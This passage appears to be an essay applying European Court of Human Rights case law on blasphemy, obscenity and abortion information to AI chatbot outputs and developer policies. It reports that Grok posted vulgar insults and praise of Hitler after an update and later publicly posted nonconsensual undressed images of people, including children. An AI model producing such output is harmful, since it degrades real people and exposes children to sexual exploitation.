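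The three dissenters replied that people were unlikely to see the film by accident, because the cinema charged for entry, excluded anyone under 17, and made the film's character clear in its announcement. They also objected to letting officials decide what counts as a contribution to debate. Later events support the dissenters, since theatres performed the original play in Vienna in 1991 and in Innsbruck in 1992, and prosecutors took no one to court.

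*Wingrove v. the United Kingdom* (1996) concerned an 18-minute video called *Visions of Ecstasy*. It shows St Teresa of Avila, a sixteenth-century nun, sitting astride the crucified Christ and kissing him. The British Board of Film Classification thought a jury would find this blasphemous and refused a certificate, so the director, Nigel Wingrove, could not legally sell or hire out the video. The Board told him the same scenes would have been acceptable for adults if the man had not been Christ.

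The Court found no violation, by 7 votes to 2. English law penalised scurrilous treatment of Christianity, not hostility to it as such, and set a high threshold for insult. The judges also thought people could easily copy and lend a video, so it might reach viewers who had not chosen it. The law protected only Christians, but the Court declined to consider what that meant for other faiths.

Judge Bernhardt, who presided, was not convinced that the film should have been banned. He voted with the majority anyway, because he thought an international judge should intervene only if the national decision "cannot be reasonably justified". The United Kingdom abolished the offence of blasphemy in England and Wales in 2008, and the Board passed the film uncut for adults in 2012.

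### A novel and a seminar

*İ.A. v. Turkey* (2005) concerned a philosophical novel with a print run of 2,000. According to one passage, Muhammad broke his fast with sexual intercourse and did not forbid sex with a corpse or a live animal. A Turkish court sentenced the publisher to two years in prison, then converted the sentence into a fine. He had to pay the equivalent of 16 US dollars in total.

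The Court found no violation, by 4 votes to 3. It called the passage an abusive attack on the Prophet, and thought the penalty proportionate because the fine was tiny and the Turkish courts had not seized the book. The dissenters wrote that nobody has to read a novel and that even a light criminal penalty leads publishers to censor themselves. They suggested it was time to revisit *Otto-Preminger-Institut* and *Wingrove*.

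Thirteen years later the Court relied on both in the case of an Austrian woman, identified in the judgment as E.S. In 2009 she gave seminars on Islam at the education institute of the right-wing Freedom Party. About thirty people attended each one, including an undercover journalist. She said that Muhammad "liked to do it with children", and asked what to call a relationship between a 56-year-old and a six-year-old, if not paedophilia. The prosecutor charged her with inciting hatred. The trial court instead convicted her of disparaging religious doctrines and fined her 480 euros.

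The Austrian courts accepted that Muhammad had married Aisha when she was six and consummated the marriage when she was nine, but they objected to the label of paedophilia. They said the term means a primary sexual interest in children before puberty, whereas this marriage lasted until Aisha was 18, and Muhammad's first wife had been fifteen years older than he was.

In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the Court unanimously found no violation. It agreed with the Austrian courts that the remarks were value judgments without a sufficient factual basis, and said that E.S. had not neutrally informed her audience of the historical background. It also reasoned that Austrian judges knew better than it did what might disturb religious peace in their country.

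The Court's reasoning about the facts is the weakest part of the judgment. E.S. said she used "paedophile" in its everyday sense, for a man who has sex with minors, and the undisputed facts gave her some basis for that. People who criticise a politician do not have to speak neutrally or with clinical precision. The Court's objection to her plural, "children", was stronger, because she had no evidence that any other wife had been so young.

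### Jeans, a newspaper and an interview

Earlier in the same year Lithuania had lost *Sekmadienis Ltd. v. Lithuania* (2018). A clothing company had put up advertisements in Vilnius that showed a tattooed young man with a halo, captioned "Jesus, what trousers!", and a woman in a white dress, captioned "Dear Mary, what a dress!". About a hundred people complained to the Catholic bishops. The consumer authority asked the bishops for an opinion and fined the company about 580 euros for offending public morals. It reasoned in part that the images promoted a way of life incompatible with a religious person's principles.

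The Court's press release, *Fining a clothing company for its “Jesus” and “Mary” advertising campaign* (2018), reports that the judges unanimously found a violation. They did not consider the advertisements gratuitously offensive and found the Lithuanian authorities' reasons inadequate. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Court warned that a minority's freedom of expression would become merely theoretical if it depended on the majority's acceptance.

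The penalties in *Tagiyev and Huseynov v. Azerbaijan* (2019) were far harsher. In 2006 Rafig Tagi, a columnist whose legal name was Tagiyev, wrote in an arts newspaper with a circulation of about 800 that Muhammad, compared with Jesus, was "simply a frightful creature". He also suggested that Islam might be represented in some European country only by a few individuals or hidden terrorists. A court sentenced him to three years in prison and his editor to four. They served more than thirteen months before the president pardoned them. An Iranian ayatollah had called for their deaths, and in 2011 an unknown attacker stabbed Tagi, who died in hospital.

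The Court ruled unanimously against Azerbaijan. The article compared Western and Eastern values, so the Court considered it a contribution to debate about the place of religion in society. The Azerbaijani judges had copied the conclusions of an official's report, which he signed the day after the investigator asked for it, and had not weighed freedom of expression at all. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Court also thought such criminal sentences could deter the press from discussing religion openly.

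In *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022), a pop singer told an interviewer that she found dinosaurs more convincing than the Bible, whose writers she described as drunk on wine and smoking herbs. A Polish court fined her 5,000 zlotys, a little over 1,100 euros. The European Court of Human Rights found, by 6 votes to 1, that this violated her freedom of expression, because the Polish courts had not shown that her joke endangered religious peace or incited hatred.

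### What separates the cases

Whether an insult contributes to debate explains only some of these results. The Lithuanian advertisements contributed nothing to any debate about religion, but the company won because the advertisements were so mild. The Turkish novel's publisher lost even though the book discussed theology at length. The judges assessed one passage of the novel in isolation, whereas in the Azerbaijani case they read the "frightful creature" remark as part of the whole article. In *E.S.* they said that a speaker cannot make an abusive remark acceptable by surrounding it with acceptable opinion. A writer cannot easily predict whether judges will read a passage alone or in context.

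Factual basis mattered a great deal in E.S. v. Austria and very little in the other cases. The Polish singer had no evidence that the Bible's authors were drunk, and a film in which God kisses the Devil cannot be fact-checked.

Religious peace is also an unreliable guide. In the Innsbruck case, the judges inferred the danger to religious peace largely from the number of Catholics. The Azerbaijani article had provoked protests in Iran and a call for two people to be killed, but the state still lost, and rightly. If angry reactions counted against a speaker, the people readiest to threaten violence would control what everyone else could say. The Court had rejected much the same reasoning when Moscow banned gay rights marches because opponents might attack them.

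A state is likely to lose if it imposed a long prison sentence, but a small fine does not ensure that it wins. The Court upheld fines of 16 dollars and 480 euros but not one of 580 euros. The Court also upheld two complete bans on films, which did more than any of these fines to keep a work from its audience.

In the seven cases, each of the four works or speeches that lost also included a sexual portrayal of a sacred figure, and none of the three that won did. The Court has never stated this as a rule, and it may be a coincidence in such a small group, especially since Georgia lost a case in 2021 over condom packets, one of which pictured a medieval queen whom the Orthodox Church venerates as a saint. Still, the sexual content probably helps explain why the judges considered some insults so grave.

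The quality of the national authorities' reasoning best explains the recent results. Austrian courts at three levels examined E.S.'s words closely. The Lithuanian authorities mostly asserted that religious people are sensitive, and the Azerbaijani courts repeated a report. Marta's saint at the card table is closer to the jeans advertisement than to *Visions of Ecstasy*, so she would have a fair chance. She could still lose if her national judges wrote a careful judgment.

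### Almost the same judges

The Court decided *E.S.* and *Tagiyev and Huseynov* thirteen months apart. Six of the seven judges sat in both cases and both rulings were unanimous, so a change of judges cannot explain the different results. Those six judges presumably saw no inconsistency, and there is none if procedure and penalty decided the cases. Tagi might well have lost if an Azerbaijani court had fined him 480 euros after a long and careful analysis, and E.S. would almost certainly have won if Austria had sent her to prison for three years.

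The principles have therefore been fairly stable, though the boundary between lawful and unlawful words has shifted. The Court has never overruled *Otto-Preminger-Institut*, and it still accepts in principle that a state may punish abusive attacks on objects of veneration. Since January 2018, however, it has asked for better reasons before accepting a particular punishment. Readers can learn from the judgments how a state should handle a prosecution for religious insult, but not which sentences nobody should write.

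### The Human Rights Committee's rule on blasphemy

The UN Human Rights Committee, which refuses to use a margin of appreciation, considers blasphemy laws and other bans on disrespect for a religion incompatible with the Covenant. The exception is for advocacy of religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, which Article 20 of the Covenant requires states to prohibit. Even then a law may not favour one religion over another, or believers over non-believers, and a state may not use it to punish criticism of religious leaders or comment on doctrine. The Court quoted this position, from paragraph 48 of General Comment No. 34, in *E.S.* but did not follow it.

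Under this rule, the bans on both films would fail, and so would the old English offence, which protected only Christians. E.S.'s conviction would also fail unless her words amounted to incitement, which the trial court had not convicted her of. Several European bodies take a similar view. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommended in 2008 that states abolish the offence of blasphemy and not punish insults to religious feelings unless they also incite hatred.

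A state can satisfy both bodies by repealing its blasphemy law. The Convention requires states to secure peaceful coexistence between religious groups, but they can do that by punishing incitement and protecting worshippers from harassment.

The Committee's rule is the better guide for anyone who is not a state, because it does not depend on deference to national judges. Its weakness is that a campaign of abuse can make life harder for a small minority without inciting anyone to a particular act. That worry is reasonable for Muslims in Austria but much less so for Catholics in Tyrol.

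### Turkey's orders against Grok

In July 2025 the dispute extended to generated text. Users of the social network X can tag Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to get a public reply. After an update, Grok posted vulgar replies in Turkish about President Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. On 9 July a court in Ankara granted a prosecutor's request to block some of this content, and the prosecutor opened an investigation into insults against the president, Atatürk and religious values.

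The Turkish internet-law scholar Yaman Akdeniz said the authorities had identified about 50 posts. The orders covered particular posts, not the whole service, although a minister said a full ban was possible if necessary. xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts. On 12 July it apologised for Grok's recent behaviour, which had included praise of Hitler in English. It blamed instructions that led the chatbot to echo the tone and views of the posts it answered.

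The orders covered insults to the president, to Atatürk and to religious values, which the Court treats differently. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), it found that Turkey had violated a man's rights by prosecuting him for insulting the president on Facebook, and it objected to a law that gives a head of state more protection than other people. Atatürk is a revered historical figure but not a religious one, so the wide margin for religious feeling does not extend to him. Only the insults to religious values resemble the case in *İ.A.*, where the Court upheld a small fine imposed after a trial, partly because the authorities had left the book on sale. That judgment gives little support for blocking posts. Even if X hides the posts only from users in Turkey, the Turkish order still needs its own justification.

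### Three requests

If a user asks a chatbot for an essay on Muhammad's marriage to Aisha, the model can report the ages given in al-Bukhari's hadith collection, explain why some modern scholars dispute them, and describe how common child marriage was at the time. It can also say that such a marriage would be a crime in most countries today. The ruling in *E.S.* doesn't count against this essay, because the Court faulted the applicant for leaving out the background that the essay provides. The Committee's rule protects the essay as comment on religion. A refusal would withhold ordinary history from both believers and critics.

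Another user wants a comic sketch in which a prophet returns and fails an interview for a job as a school chaplain. A state might be free to punish a sufficiently abusive version, but this one is closer to the jeans advertisements than to the film about syphilis. The model should write it, and should apply the same standard to every religion. If it would write the scene about Jesus, it needs a reason to refuse the same scene about Muhammad, and the developer's expectation of more complaints is a poor reason. If the user says he will perform the sketch in a country that imprisons people for blasphemy, a warning would help him more than a refusal.

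A third user asks for fifty obscene insults to Muhammad and gives no purpose. The insults would contain no argument and have no factual basis, and the user loses little if the model refuses, since anyone can write an insult. If the user wants to post them on a mosque's page, or asks for insults to Muslims themselves, the model should refuse because the user is targeting people. If the user only wants to read them, the case for refusing is weaker. The developer may still decide that its product won't write strings of abuse about any religion, but it should present this as its own policy and not as a requirement of human rights law.

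### One reader and no obvious speaker

In all four judgments in favour of states, the Court assumed that the offensive material could reach people it would hurt. In the Innsbruck case it relied on the advertising for the film, and in *E.S.* on the publicity for the seminars. A private answer from a chatbot has one reader, who asked for it, so the Innsbruck dissenters' argument about a willing audience is even stronger here than it was for a cinema.

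The objection based on *Wingrove* is that people copy things. A user can paste the sketch into a public forum within seconds, and can ask for a hundred versions. But a user who posts the sketch has published it, and the law of his country can deal with him as it deals with Marta. Grok's replies on X were different, because one person's request produced a post that anybody could read. A company that automatically publishes a model's output can no longer rely much on the defence that the reader asked for it, and has more reason to restrain abuse in public replies than in private ones.

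Generated text also makes it harder to say who is speaking. The Austrian judges asked whether E.S. had meant to contribute to a debate or to defame, and the Strasbourg court added that someone who called herself an expert must have known that her remarks were partly untrue. With a chatbot, the user's purpose may be clear while nobody at the company knows that the text exists. Courts have long held people responsible for words they did not write, including the Turkish publisher and the Azerbaijani editor, who received a longer sentence than his columnist. But the editor had approved the article before it went to print. For generated text, it makes more sense to ask what the user requested and what the developer could have foreseen when it wrote the model's instructions.

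The strongest reason for deference to Austrian judges in these cases was that they knew what would offend people in Tyrol. A request in German may not show whether the reader is in Innsbruck or Berlin, let alone who else will see the text. If a model applied the Tyrolean standard to every German speaker, it would impose a local restriction on people whose courts and parliaments had never adopted it.

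## Sexual content and the protection of morals

Since the 1970s the Court has given states latitude over sexual content because Europeans disagree about morals. It still gives this reason in almost the same words, but it has become reluctant to accept bans that cover adults who want the material.

### The Little Red Schoolbook

In 1970 Richard Handyside, who ran a small publishing firm in London, bought the British rights to *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for pupils aged twelve and over. It cost thirty pence and gave advice on teachers, lessons and the school system. Twenty-six of its 208 pages were about sex. After newspapers described the contents, the police searched Handyside's premises under the Obscene Publications Acts. Over two days they seized about 1,200 of the 20,000 copies printed.

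A magistrate fined Handyside £50 in all and ordered the police to destroy the seized books. On appeal, the court heard seven experts for the prosecution and nine for him. It accepted that much of the advice was accurate and useful, but held that the book would tend to "deprave and corrupt" many of the children likely to read it. One passage told readers not to feel guilty about smoking pot or sleeping with a boyfriend or girlfriend just because adults disapproved, without mentioning that either might be illegal. Another suggested that readers might get good ideas from pornography.

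Publishers in eleven other European countries had released translations, some of them adapted. Nobody prosecuted the book in Northern Ireland, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man. A Glasgow magistrate acquitted a bookseller who had sold it, though it is unclear from the file whether he had sold the original edition. While his appeal was pending, Handyside softened several passages for a revised edition, which English prosecutors did not prosecute.

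The European Court of Human Rights' *Handyside v. The United Kingdom* (1976) found no violation of freedom of expression, by 13 votes to 1. The judges could find no uniform European conception of morals. They thought national authorities, through their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", were better placed to say what morals required and whether a penalty was necessary. They gave particular weight to the age of the book's intended readers. The book's free circulation abroad did not change their conclusion, because each state had acted on the views prevailing in its own territory, and some foreign editions left out the disputed passages.

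Judge Mosler dissented because the authorities had stopped less than a tenth of the copies and had not tried to stop the others, so their measures could never have protected the young. He also found it hard to see why London needed a measure that the rest of the United Kingdom did without.

### Protecting speech that offends

In the same judgment the Court protected ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", which is hard to reconcile with its deference on morals. A book about sex usually shocks people because it goes against their moral views. If a state may ban what those views condemn, and its own officials are the best judges of what that is, a publisher loses the protection when he most needs it.

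The two statements are compatible if a state has to show harm beyond shock. Local officials can then help judge how likely the harm is, but the public's disgust does not count as harm. *Handyside* mostly fits this reading. The English judges feared that children would break the law or imitate the cruelty in some pornography, and the European Court considered the judges entitled to think so.

However, local knowledge supports this conclusion less well than the Court supposed. London judges certainly knew more than Strasbourg judges about what English parents would find shocking. But whether a handbook leads fourteen-year-olds to harm themselves is a question about adolescents, and nobody had to know England well to ask what had happened in Denmark, where the book had by then been on sale for two years. The legal academic Steve Foster suggests in *Fifty years after Handyside* that the prosecution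 revealed much about the public morals of the British establishment at the time. Britons could not buy the uncensored text until 2014, according to EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook*.

### Three paintings in Fribourg

In 1981 the Swiss canton of Fribourg celebrated 500 years in the Confederation, and nine local people organised an exhibition of contemporary art in a former seminary. Over three nights, Josef Felix Müller painted three large pictures there of men having sex with each other and with animals. Entry was free and there was no age limit. A father complained that his daughter, a minor, had reacted violently to the pictures, and another visitor apparently threw one to the floor and trampled on it. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Müller et al. v. Switzerland* (1988), a local court fined Müller and the nine organisers 300 francs each and placed the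 paintings in a museum, where only a few serious specialists could see them.

The Swiss courts objected that the paintings would grossly offend an ordinary person's sense of sexual propriety. They did not say that the paintings would lead anyone to do anything, and the trial court even said that they would not arouse such a person. The European Court did not find the objection unreasonable and upheld both the fines and the confiscation, so in this case offence alone was enough to justify them.

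The best defence of the fines is that visitors had too little warning. The Swiss Federal Court asked whether a work would offend "the unsuspecting visitor", and a family that walks into a free exhibition at a civic festival may well be unsuspecting. Müller replied that people who go to see experimental art should expect surprises and can look away. That is fair for adults, but the organisers could easily have put up a notice at the door.

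The same defence does not justify the confiscation. The European Commission of Human Rights had unanimously accepted the fines but considered, by 11 votes to 3, that taking the paintings violated the Convention. In a separate opinion, reproduced on the legal database Lexploria, Judge De Meyer agreed that the fines were sufficient on their own. Müller said he had shown similar pictures in Basel in February 1982 and nobody had thought them obscene. In January 1988, four months before the Strasbourg judgment, the Swiss trial court ordered the paintings returned because the confiscation had served its purpose. Judge Spielmann, whose dissent is also on Lexploria, asked how something could have been necessary in 1982 if it was no longer necessary in 1988.

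A precaution can become unnecessary over time. But the Swiss court said it wanted to keep Müller from showing the paintings again without safeguards, and it could have done that by requiring an age limit and a warning.

### A classic novel and a seized magazine

In 1999 Rahmi Akdaş published a Turkish translation of *Les onze mille verges* (1907), an erotic novel by the French poet Guillaume Apollinaire. The novel includes scenes of sadism, paedophilia and necrophilia. A Turkish court fined Akdaş about 1,100 euros and ordered all copies destroyed, according to The Irish Times' *Turkey censured for banning erotic novel*.

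In *Akdas v. Turkey* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. It accepted that member states have their own cultural, historical and religious particularities. But Bianet, a Turkish news site, quotes the court as saying that respect for these could not go so far as to keep readers of a particular language, in this case Turkish, from "a work belonging to the European literary heritage".

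The literary heritage test is unconvincing, as Strasbourg Observers (2010), a blog about the Court, pointed out. France itself had banned the novel until 1970. The blog asks whether the effect on morals would be any different if an internationally unknown Latvian author had written a similar book. It would not, because an author's fame does not protect the reader. Literary merit is a reason to value a book, but young writers also need protection, and their work has not had time to become part of a literary heritage.

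The Court relied on a better reason six years later. In 2006 a court in Ankara ordered the seizure of all 375 copies of an issue of *Kaos GL*, the magazine of a Turkish association for LGBT rights. The issue dealt with pornography related to homosexuality and contained explicit pictures. Prosecutors charged the editor with publishing obscene images. PILA's *ECtHR rules Turkey's seizure of LGBT magazine violated Article 10* (2016) reports that a court acquitted him in 2007 because the police had seized the magazine before anyone could distribute it. The court also ordered the return of the copies, but the state held them for more than five years, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

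In *Kaos GL v. Turkey* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Turkey had violated the Convention by seizing an issue of a magazine. The judges accepted that Turkey might need to keep the issue from minors, but held that this could not justify keeping it from everyone. The authorities could have banned its sale to people under 18, required a cover with a warning, or limited it to subscribers. FLAC, an Irish legal-aid organisation, notes that the Court also criticised the Turkish courts' justification for the seizure as broad and unreasoned.

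### What a state may still restrict

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Pryanishnikov v. Russia* (2019) shows the change most clearly. Sergey Pryanishnikov owned the rights to more than 1,500 erotic films, all of which Russia's culture ministry had approved for adults. Another ministry refused him a licence to copy films because he might be involved in making pornography, though the police had questioned him only as a witness. The judges repeated the passage from *Handyside* about Europe's lack of a uniform conception of morals, then unanimously ruled against Russia. They found that the Russian courts had relied on assumptions and that a ban covering every audience went further than protecting children required.

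In a separate opinion, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque wrote that, under the case law on pornography, a state may protect children from it and believers from sexual portrayals of sacred figures, but adults are otherwise free to choose. He concluded that a state may not, in principle, punish adults for producing pornography with other adults or distributing it to them.

This goes somewhat further than the judgments. Turkey and Russia lost partly because their courts gave poor reasons, so a state whose courts reasoned carefully might still win. In *Hoare v. the United Kingdom* (1997), the Commission accepted a man's conviction for distributing obscene videos to a limited circle, since nobody could control where the tapes went next. In 2005 the Court rejected a complaint about a man's punishment for website material that *Artistic expression*, a summary by the Court's registry, describes as "seriously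 obscene". The summary still records a wide margin for protecting minors, although a state may not use it merely to hide same-sex relationships from them, as Lithuania did with a book of fairy tales.

Pinto de Albuquerque argued that states must ban extreme pornography (for example, depictions of sexual violence) even for adults, because it contributes to violence against women. He also noted that a 1923 treaty still requires twenty Council of Europe states to punish trade in obscene material of every kind. In *Pryanishnikov v Russia (App. No.25047/05), judgment of 10 September 2019*, Beattie (2019) considers his conclusions about the duty to ban extreme pornography and the conflict with international norms overstated.

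A state therefore has the most latitude when it keeps sexual material from children, and a good deal when it keeps it from people who don't want to see it. It has much less when it stops willing adults from getting fiction or pictures that other adults agreed to make. This order makes sense because a child may not understand what a story leaves out, and a passer-by has not chosen to see the material. An adult who buys an erotic novel has chosen it, and people who dislike it don't have to buy it.

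### Invented adults and real people

National laws on pornography for adults still differ widely. Pinto de Albuquerque's survey describes a general ban in Russia, while German law mainly keeps pornography from minors and forbids material involving violence or animals. In the United States, the test for obscenity depends partly on local community standards, but a work with serious literary or artistic value is protected nationwide.

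National laws differ much less on sexual images of children. The judge wrote that treaties and customary international law require states to criminalise making, possessing and distributing them. The remaining differences mostly concern pictures in which no real child appears. In 2002 the US Supreme Court protected some sexual material that only seems to depict minors, and photorealistic generated images have made the distinction between real and apparent minors harder to enforce.

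States have also begun to agree about sexual images of real adults who did not consent. In 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that generate such images or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies in all 27 member states, which keep their separate laws on ordinary pornography.

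Agreement is easier here because the restriction does not depend on views about sex. A woman whose colleague makes a naked picture of her from a holiday photograph has lost control of something intimate, whether she lives in a conservative town or a permissive one. Lawyers would discuss her case under the right to private life, which can require a state to act. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a stepfather had hidden a camera in a bathroom to film his fourteen-year-old stepdaughter. The Grand Chamber found that Sweden had violated her rights because its law gave her no remedy against him.

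The response to Grok showed how widely governments share this concern. Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking the chatbot to undress people in photographs, and it posted many of the results publicly, including sexualised pictures of children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia followed a day later. Both governments restored access within about a month, after the company promised safeguards. The blocks seem to reflect more than local morals, although both countries restrict ordinary pornography much more than most of Europe does. Indonesia's communications minister described sexual deepfakes made without consent as a violation of human rights and dignity, and European regulators were investigating the same pictures.

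### What the developers allow

All four of the large developers considered here forbid sexual content about minors, including invented ones. They have differed about adults.

- **OpenAI.** The February 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, told them not to write erotica except where the context made it appropriate, such as creative writing. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that adults who verified their age would be able to get erotica from December. The company postponed this, and in March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely.
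- **xAI.** It has been the most permissive. In August 2025 it gave its image generator a "spicy" mode for sexual content, while its written policy forbade pornographic depictions of real people.
- **Anthropic.** Its usage policy of September 2025 prohibited sexually explicit content, including descriptions of sex acts and erotic chats.
- **Google.** Its policy of December 2024 prohibited content made for pornography or sexual gratification, with possible exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic work.

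The companies wrote these policies for users everywhere, with no separate standard of decency for each country. The main exception came after the Grok scandal, when X said it would block users from creating pictures of real people in revealing clothes in places where this is illegal. This is an odd rule to vary by country, because the person undressed in a picture objects to it wherever the user is. A company has a good reason to vary its rules on erotic fiction, since the laws differ and the characters aren't real.

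Age checks have varied more. Anthropic requires users of its consumer chatbot to be adults and asks them to confirm that they are. In 2025 Google began testing software in the United States that estimates a person's age from their activity. OpenAI introduced a similar system in January 2026 that places likely minors under stricter rules. Adults it misjudges can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. When xAI launched its spicy mode, the app asked for a year of birth, which a child can make up.

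Mosler's objection in *Handyside* applies to a check that weak, since a measure that misses most of the young people it is meant to protect can hardly be necessary. Pinto de Albuquerque replied to a similar worry that some people will always get round an age check, and that this is no reason to have none. He added the conditions that the firm checking ages should have no links to the pornography industry, and that nobody should be able to connect a person's identity with what they looked at. A chatbot company would find the second condition hard to meet, because it often stores the conversation under the same account it has verified.

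### One story in three cities

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a sexually explicit story about a fictional married couple in their forties who enjoy a weekend at a seaside hotel. She has proved she is an adult, and the developer allows erotica where it is legal.

In Berlin the model can write the story. It contains no violence and no animals, so German law mainly restricts minors' access to it. Asking users to enter their year of birth would probably not satisfy the German authorities, but this user has passed a proper age check.

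The answer is less certain in Ankara. Turkey still punishes obscene publications, and *Akdaş* is of little help because a new story about a hotel is not part of Europe's literary heritage. *Kaos GL* is more helpful because the story goes to one adult who asked for it. If Turkey fined the company, the company would have a reasonable case in Strasbourg, though it would first have to lose in the Turkish courts. A cautious developer might withhold explicit scenes in Turkey until its lawyers were satisfied. Its reason would be legal risk, so it should not tell the user that her request was harmful.

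In Jakarta the developer has a clearer legal reason to refuse. Indonesia's 2008 pornography law covers writing as well as pictures, and no one there can apply to the European Court. The model can explain that it cannot provide explicit scenes in Indonesia and offer a love story without them. The Indonesian law does not justify giving the woman in Berlin the same version.

If any of the three users asks only for a romantic story, the model should not give her explicit scenes without asking first, which is easy to do. Otherwise she would be in the same position as the unsuspecting visitor in Fribourg. If she wants the husband to be a named colleague, with a naked picture made from his staff photograph, the model should refuse whichever of the three cities she is in.

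## Information about abortion where abortion law is left to states

The Court gives states wide latitude to decide when a woman may have an abortion, but much less to restrict what others may tell her about it. In two cases against Ireland, it accepted a ban on nearly all abortions but rejected an order that stopped counsellors from telling women about clinics abroad.

### Three women who travelled to England

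Irish voters put the right to life of the unborn into their constitution in 1983. Abortion was then lawful in Ireland only if the pregnancy endangered the woman's life. Three women known as A, B and C went to England for abortions and later complained to the European Court of Human Rights. A and B wanted abortions for their health or well-being. C had a rare cancer and feared that pregnancy would bring it back.

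In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled against A and B by 11 votes to 6. It acknowledged that A would have qualified for an abortion on health and well-being grounds in about 40 of the 47 member states, B on well-being grounds in about 35, and either of them on request in about 30. But it held that this consensus among states did not decisively narrow Ireland's latitude, because Europeans had no agreed view on when life begins. It reasoned that a state free to protect the unborn must also have latitude in weighing that protection against the woman's rights.

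The six dissenters replied that this merged two questions, because states can disagree about when life begins and still agree, as most did, that a woman's health counts for more than the foetus. Judge Finlay Geoghegan, who voted with the majority, doubted that the other states' laws showed any such agreement, since a country that saw no public interest in protecting the unborn would not have weighed the two against each other. But most of the laws that allowed abortion on request set a time limit, which suggests that those countries did give the foetus some weight, so the dissenters have the better argument on this point.

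C won unanimously. She had a right to an abortion if her life was at risk, but Ireland had no procedure for her to find out whether it was. If she and a doctor judged the risk wrongly, both could go to prison. The Court held that once a state allows abortion in some circumstances, it must give women an effective way to establish whether they qualify.

### The Dublin counsellors

In the 1980s two non-profit organisations, Open Door and Dublin Well Woman, counselled pregnant women in Dublin. They did not advise for or against abortion, but if a woman wanted to consider it, they referred her to a clinic in Great Britain that they had inspected. An anti-abortion society took them to court. In 1988 the Irish Supreme Court permanently barred the organisations from helping women to travel for abortions, including by telling the women how to find or contact a foreign clinic. It reasoned that a counsellor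 who gives a woman a clinic's telephone number knowingly helps to end an unborn life.

In *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights found, by 15 votes to 8, that Ireland's ban on information about abortion clinics abroad violated freedom of expression. The court accepted that Ireland was protecting morals and had a wide margin of appreciation in doing so. But it examined the ban closely because travelling abroad for an abortion was not a crime in Ireland and the clinics were lawful where they operated.

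The European Court objected first to the injunction's breadth, which it thought was enough on its own to make the ban disproportionate. The injunction was permanent and applied to every pregnant woman, whatever her age, health or reasons. Earlier in 1992 the Irish Supreme Court had allowed an abortion for a suicidal 14-year-old who said she had been raped, and the government conceded that the injunction could no longer apply to women in her position.

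The judges also rejected the claim that information leads directly to an abortion. The counsellors explained the options and left the decision to the woman, and some women surely decided against an abortion. Anyone could also find the clinics in British magazines or the London telephone directory, and more than 3,500 Irish women a year were still having abortions in Britain. The ban also endangered women's health. Without proper counselling, some women had abortions later in pregnancy and missed the usual medical care afterwards. The harm probably fell most on women with less education, who were less able to find the information for themselves.

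The point about other sources is the weakest of these. Judge Matscher, who dissented, saw a considerable difference between an advertisement in a magazine and an organised advice service, and thought a measure could be appropriate without being completely effective. He was right on the second point, since few laws stop everything they forbid. The health argument is stronger, because it is about a harm the ban causes even if it prevents some abortions. It rested largely on one public health expert's opinion, but the government did not dispute it.

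Irish voters approved a right to information about abortion abroad in a referendum a month after the judgment. The High Court lifted the order against Dublin Well Woman in June 1995, according to a notice on Lexploria.

### A ship off Portugal and delayed tests in Poland

In August 2004 the Dutch foundation Women on Waves sailed a chartered ship, the *Borndiep*, towards Portugal, which then punished most abortions. The foundation and two Portuguese groups planned to hold meetings on board about contraception, sexually transmitted infections and changing the abortion law. A minister banned the ship from Portuguese waters and the navy sent a warship to block it. The government said the activists might distribute abortion pills, and pointed out that they had been free to come ashore and speak.

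In *Women On Waves et autres c. Portugal* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Portugal had violated the groups' freedom of expression. The court held that this freedom also protects how people choose to communicate, and that the ship was an essential part of the groups' protest. It found no sufficiently serious sign that they meant to break Portuguese abortion law, and reasoned that the authorities could have seized the pills if they were worried about them.

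The Polish cases concern information that a woman needs to use a right she already has. In *R.R. v. Poland* (2011), a scan in the applicant's 18th week of pregnancy showed that the foetus might be malformed. Polish law then allowed abortion for a severe malformation, but doctors put off the genetic tests for weeks. When the results confirmed a disorder, the hospital told her it was too late for an abortion. The European Court of Human Rights found violations of the right to private life and of the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment. Inimõiguste giid's *Euroopa Inimõiguste Kohus*, an Estonian guide to human rights, explains that a state which allows abortion for malformation must have a framework that guarantees women full and reliable information about the foetus's health.

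More recently, Poland lost a case partly because women could not tell what the law was. In October 2020 its Constitutional Court ruled out abortion for foetal abnormalities, but the government did not publish the ruling until 2021. The applicant, whom Pulse-Z identifies as A.R. from Kraków, wanted to end her pregnancy after doctors detected genetic disorders. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Poland*, it was unclear during those months whether such abortions were still legal. The restriction lacked a proper basis in law because of this uncertainty and because of how the Polish court was composed.

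### Why latitude over abortion does not extend to information

States have latitude over abortion because Europeans disagree about how much protection the unborn should have. When a counsellor tells a woman that a clinic exists, the woman still has to decide whether to end her pregnancy. She may also need the same information for purposes the state accepts, such as finding out whether she qualifies for a legal exception, getting care after an abortion abroad, or making up her mind about the law. A state therefore needs a reason beyond its disapproval of abortion to withhold the information.

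In *A, B and C* the Court saw "a clear distinction" between banning information about abortion and choosing when to allow abortion. It also found Ireland's ban on abortion proportionate, partly because women could lawfully travel abroad for one and could get information and medical care in Ireland. The ban would have been harder to defend if the old injunction had still been in force.

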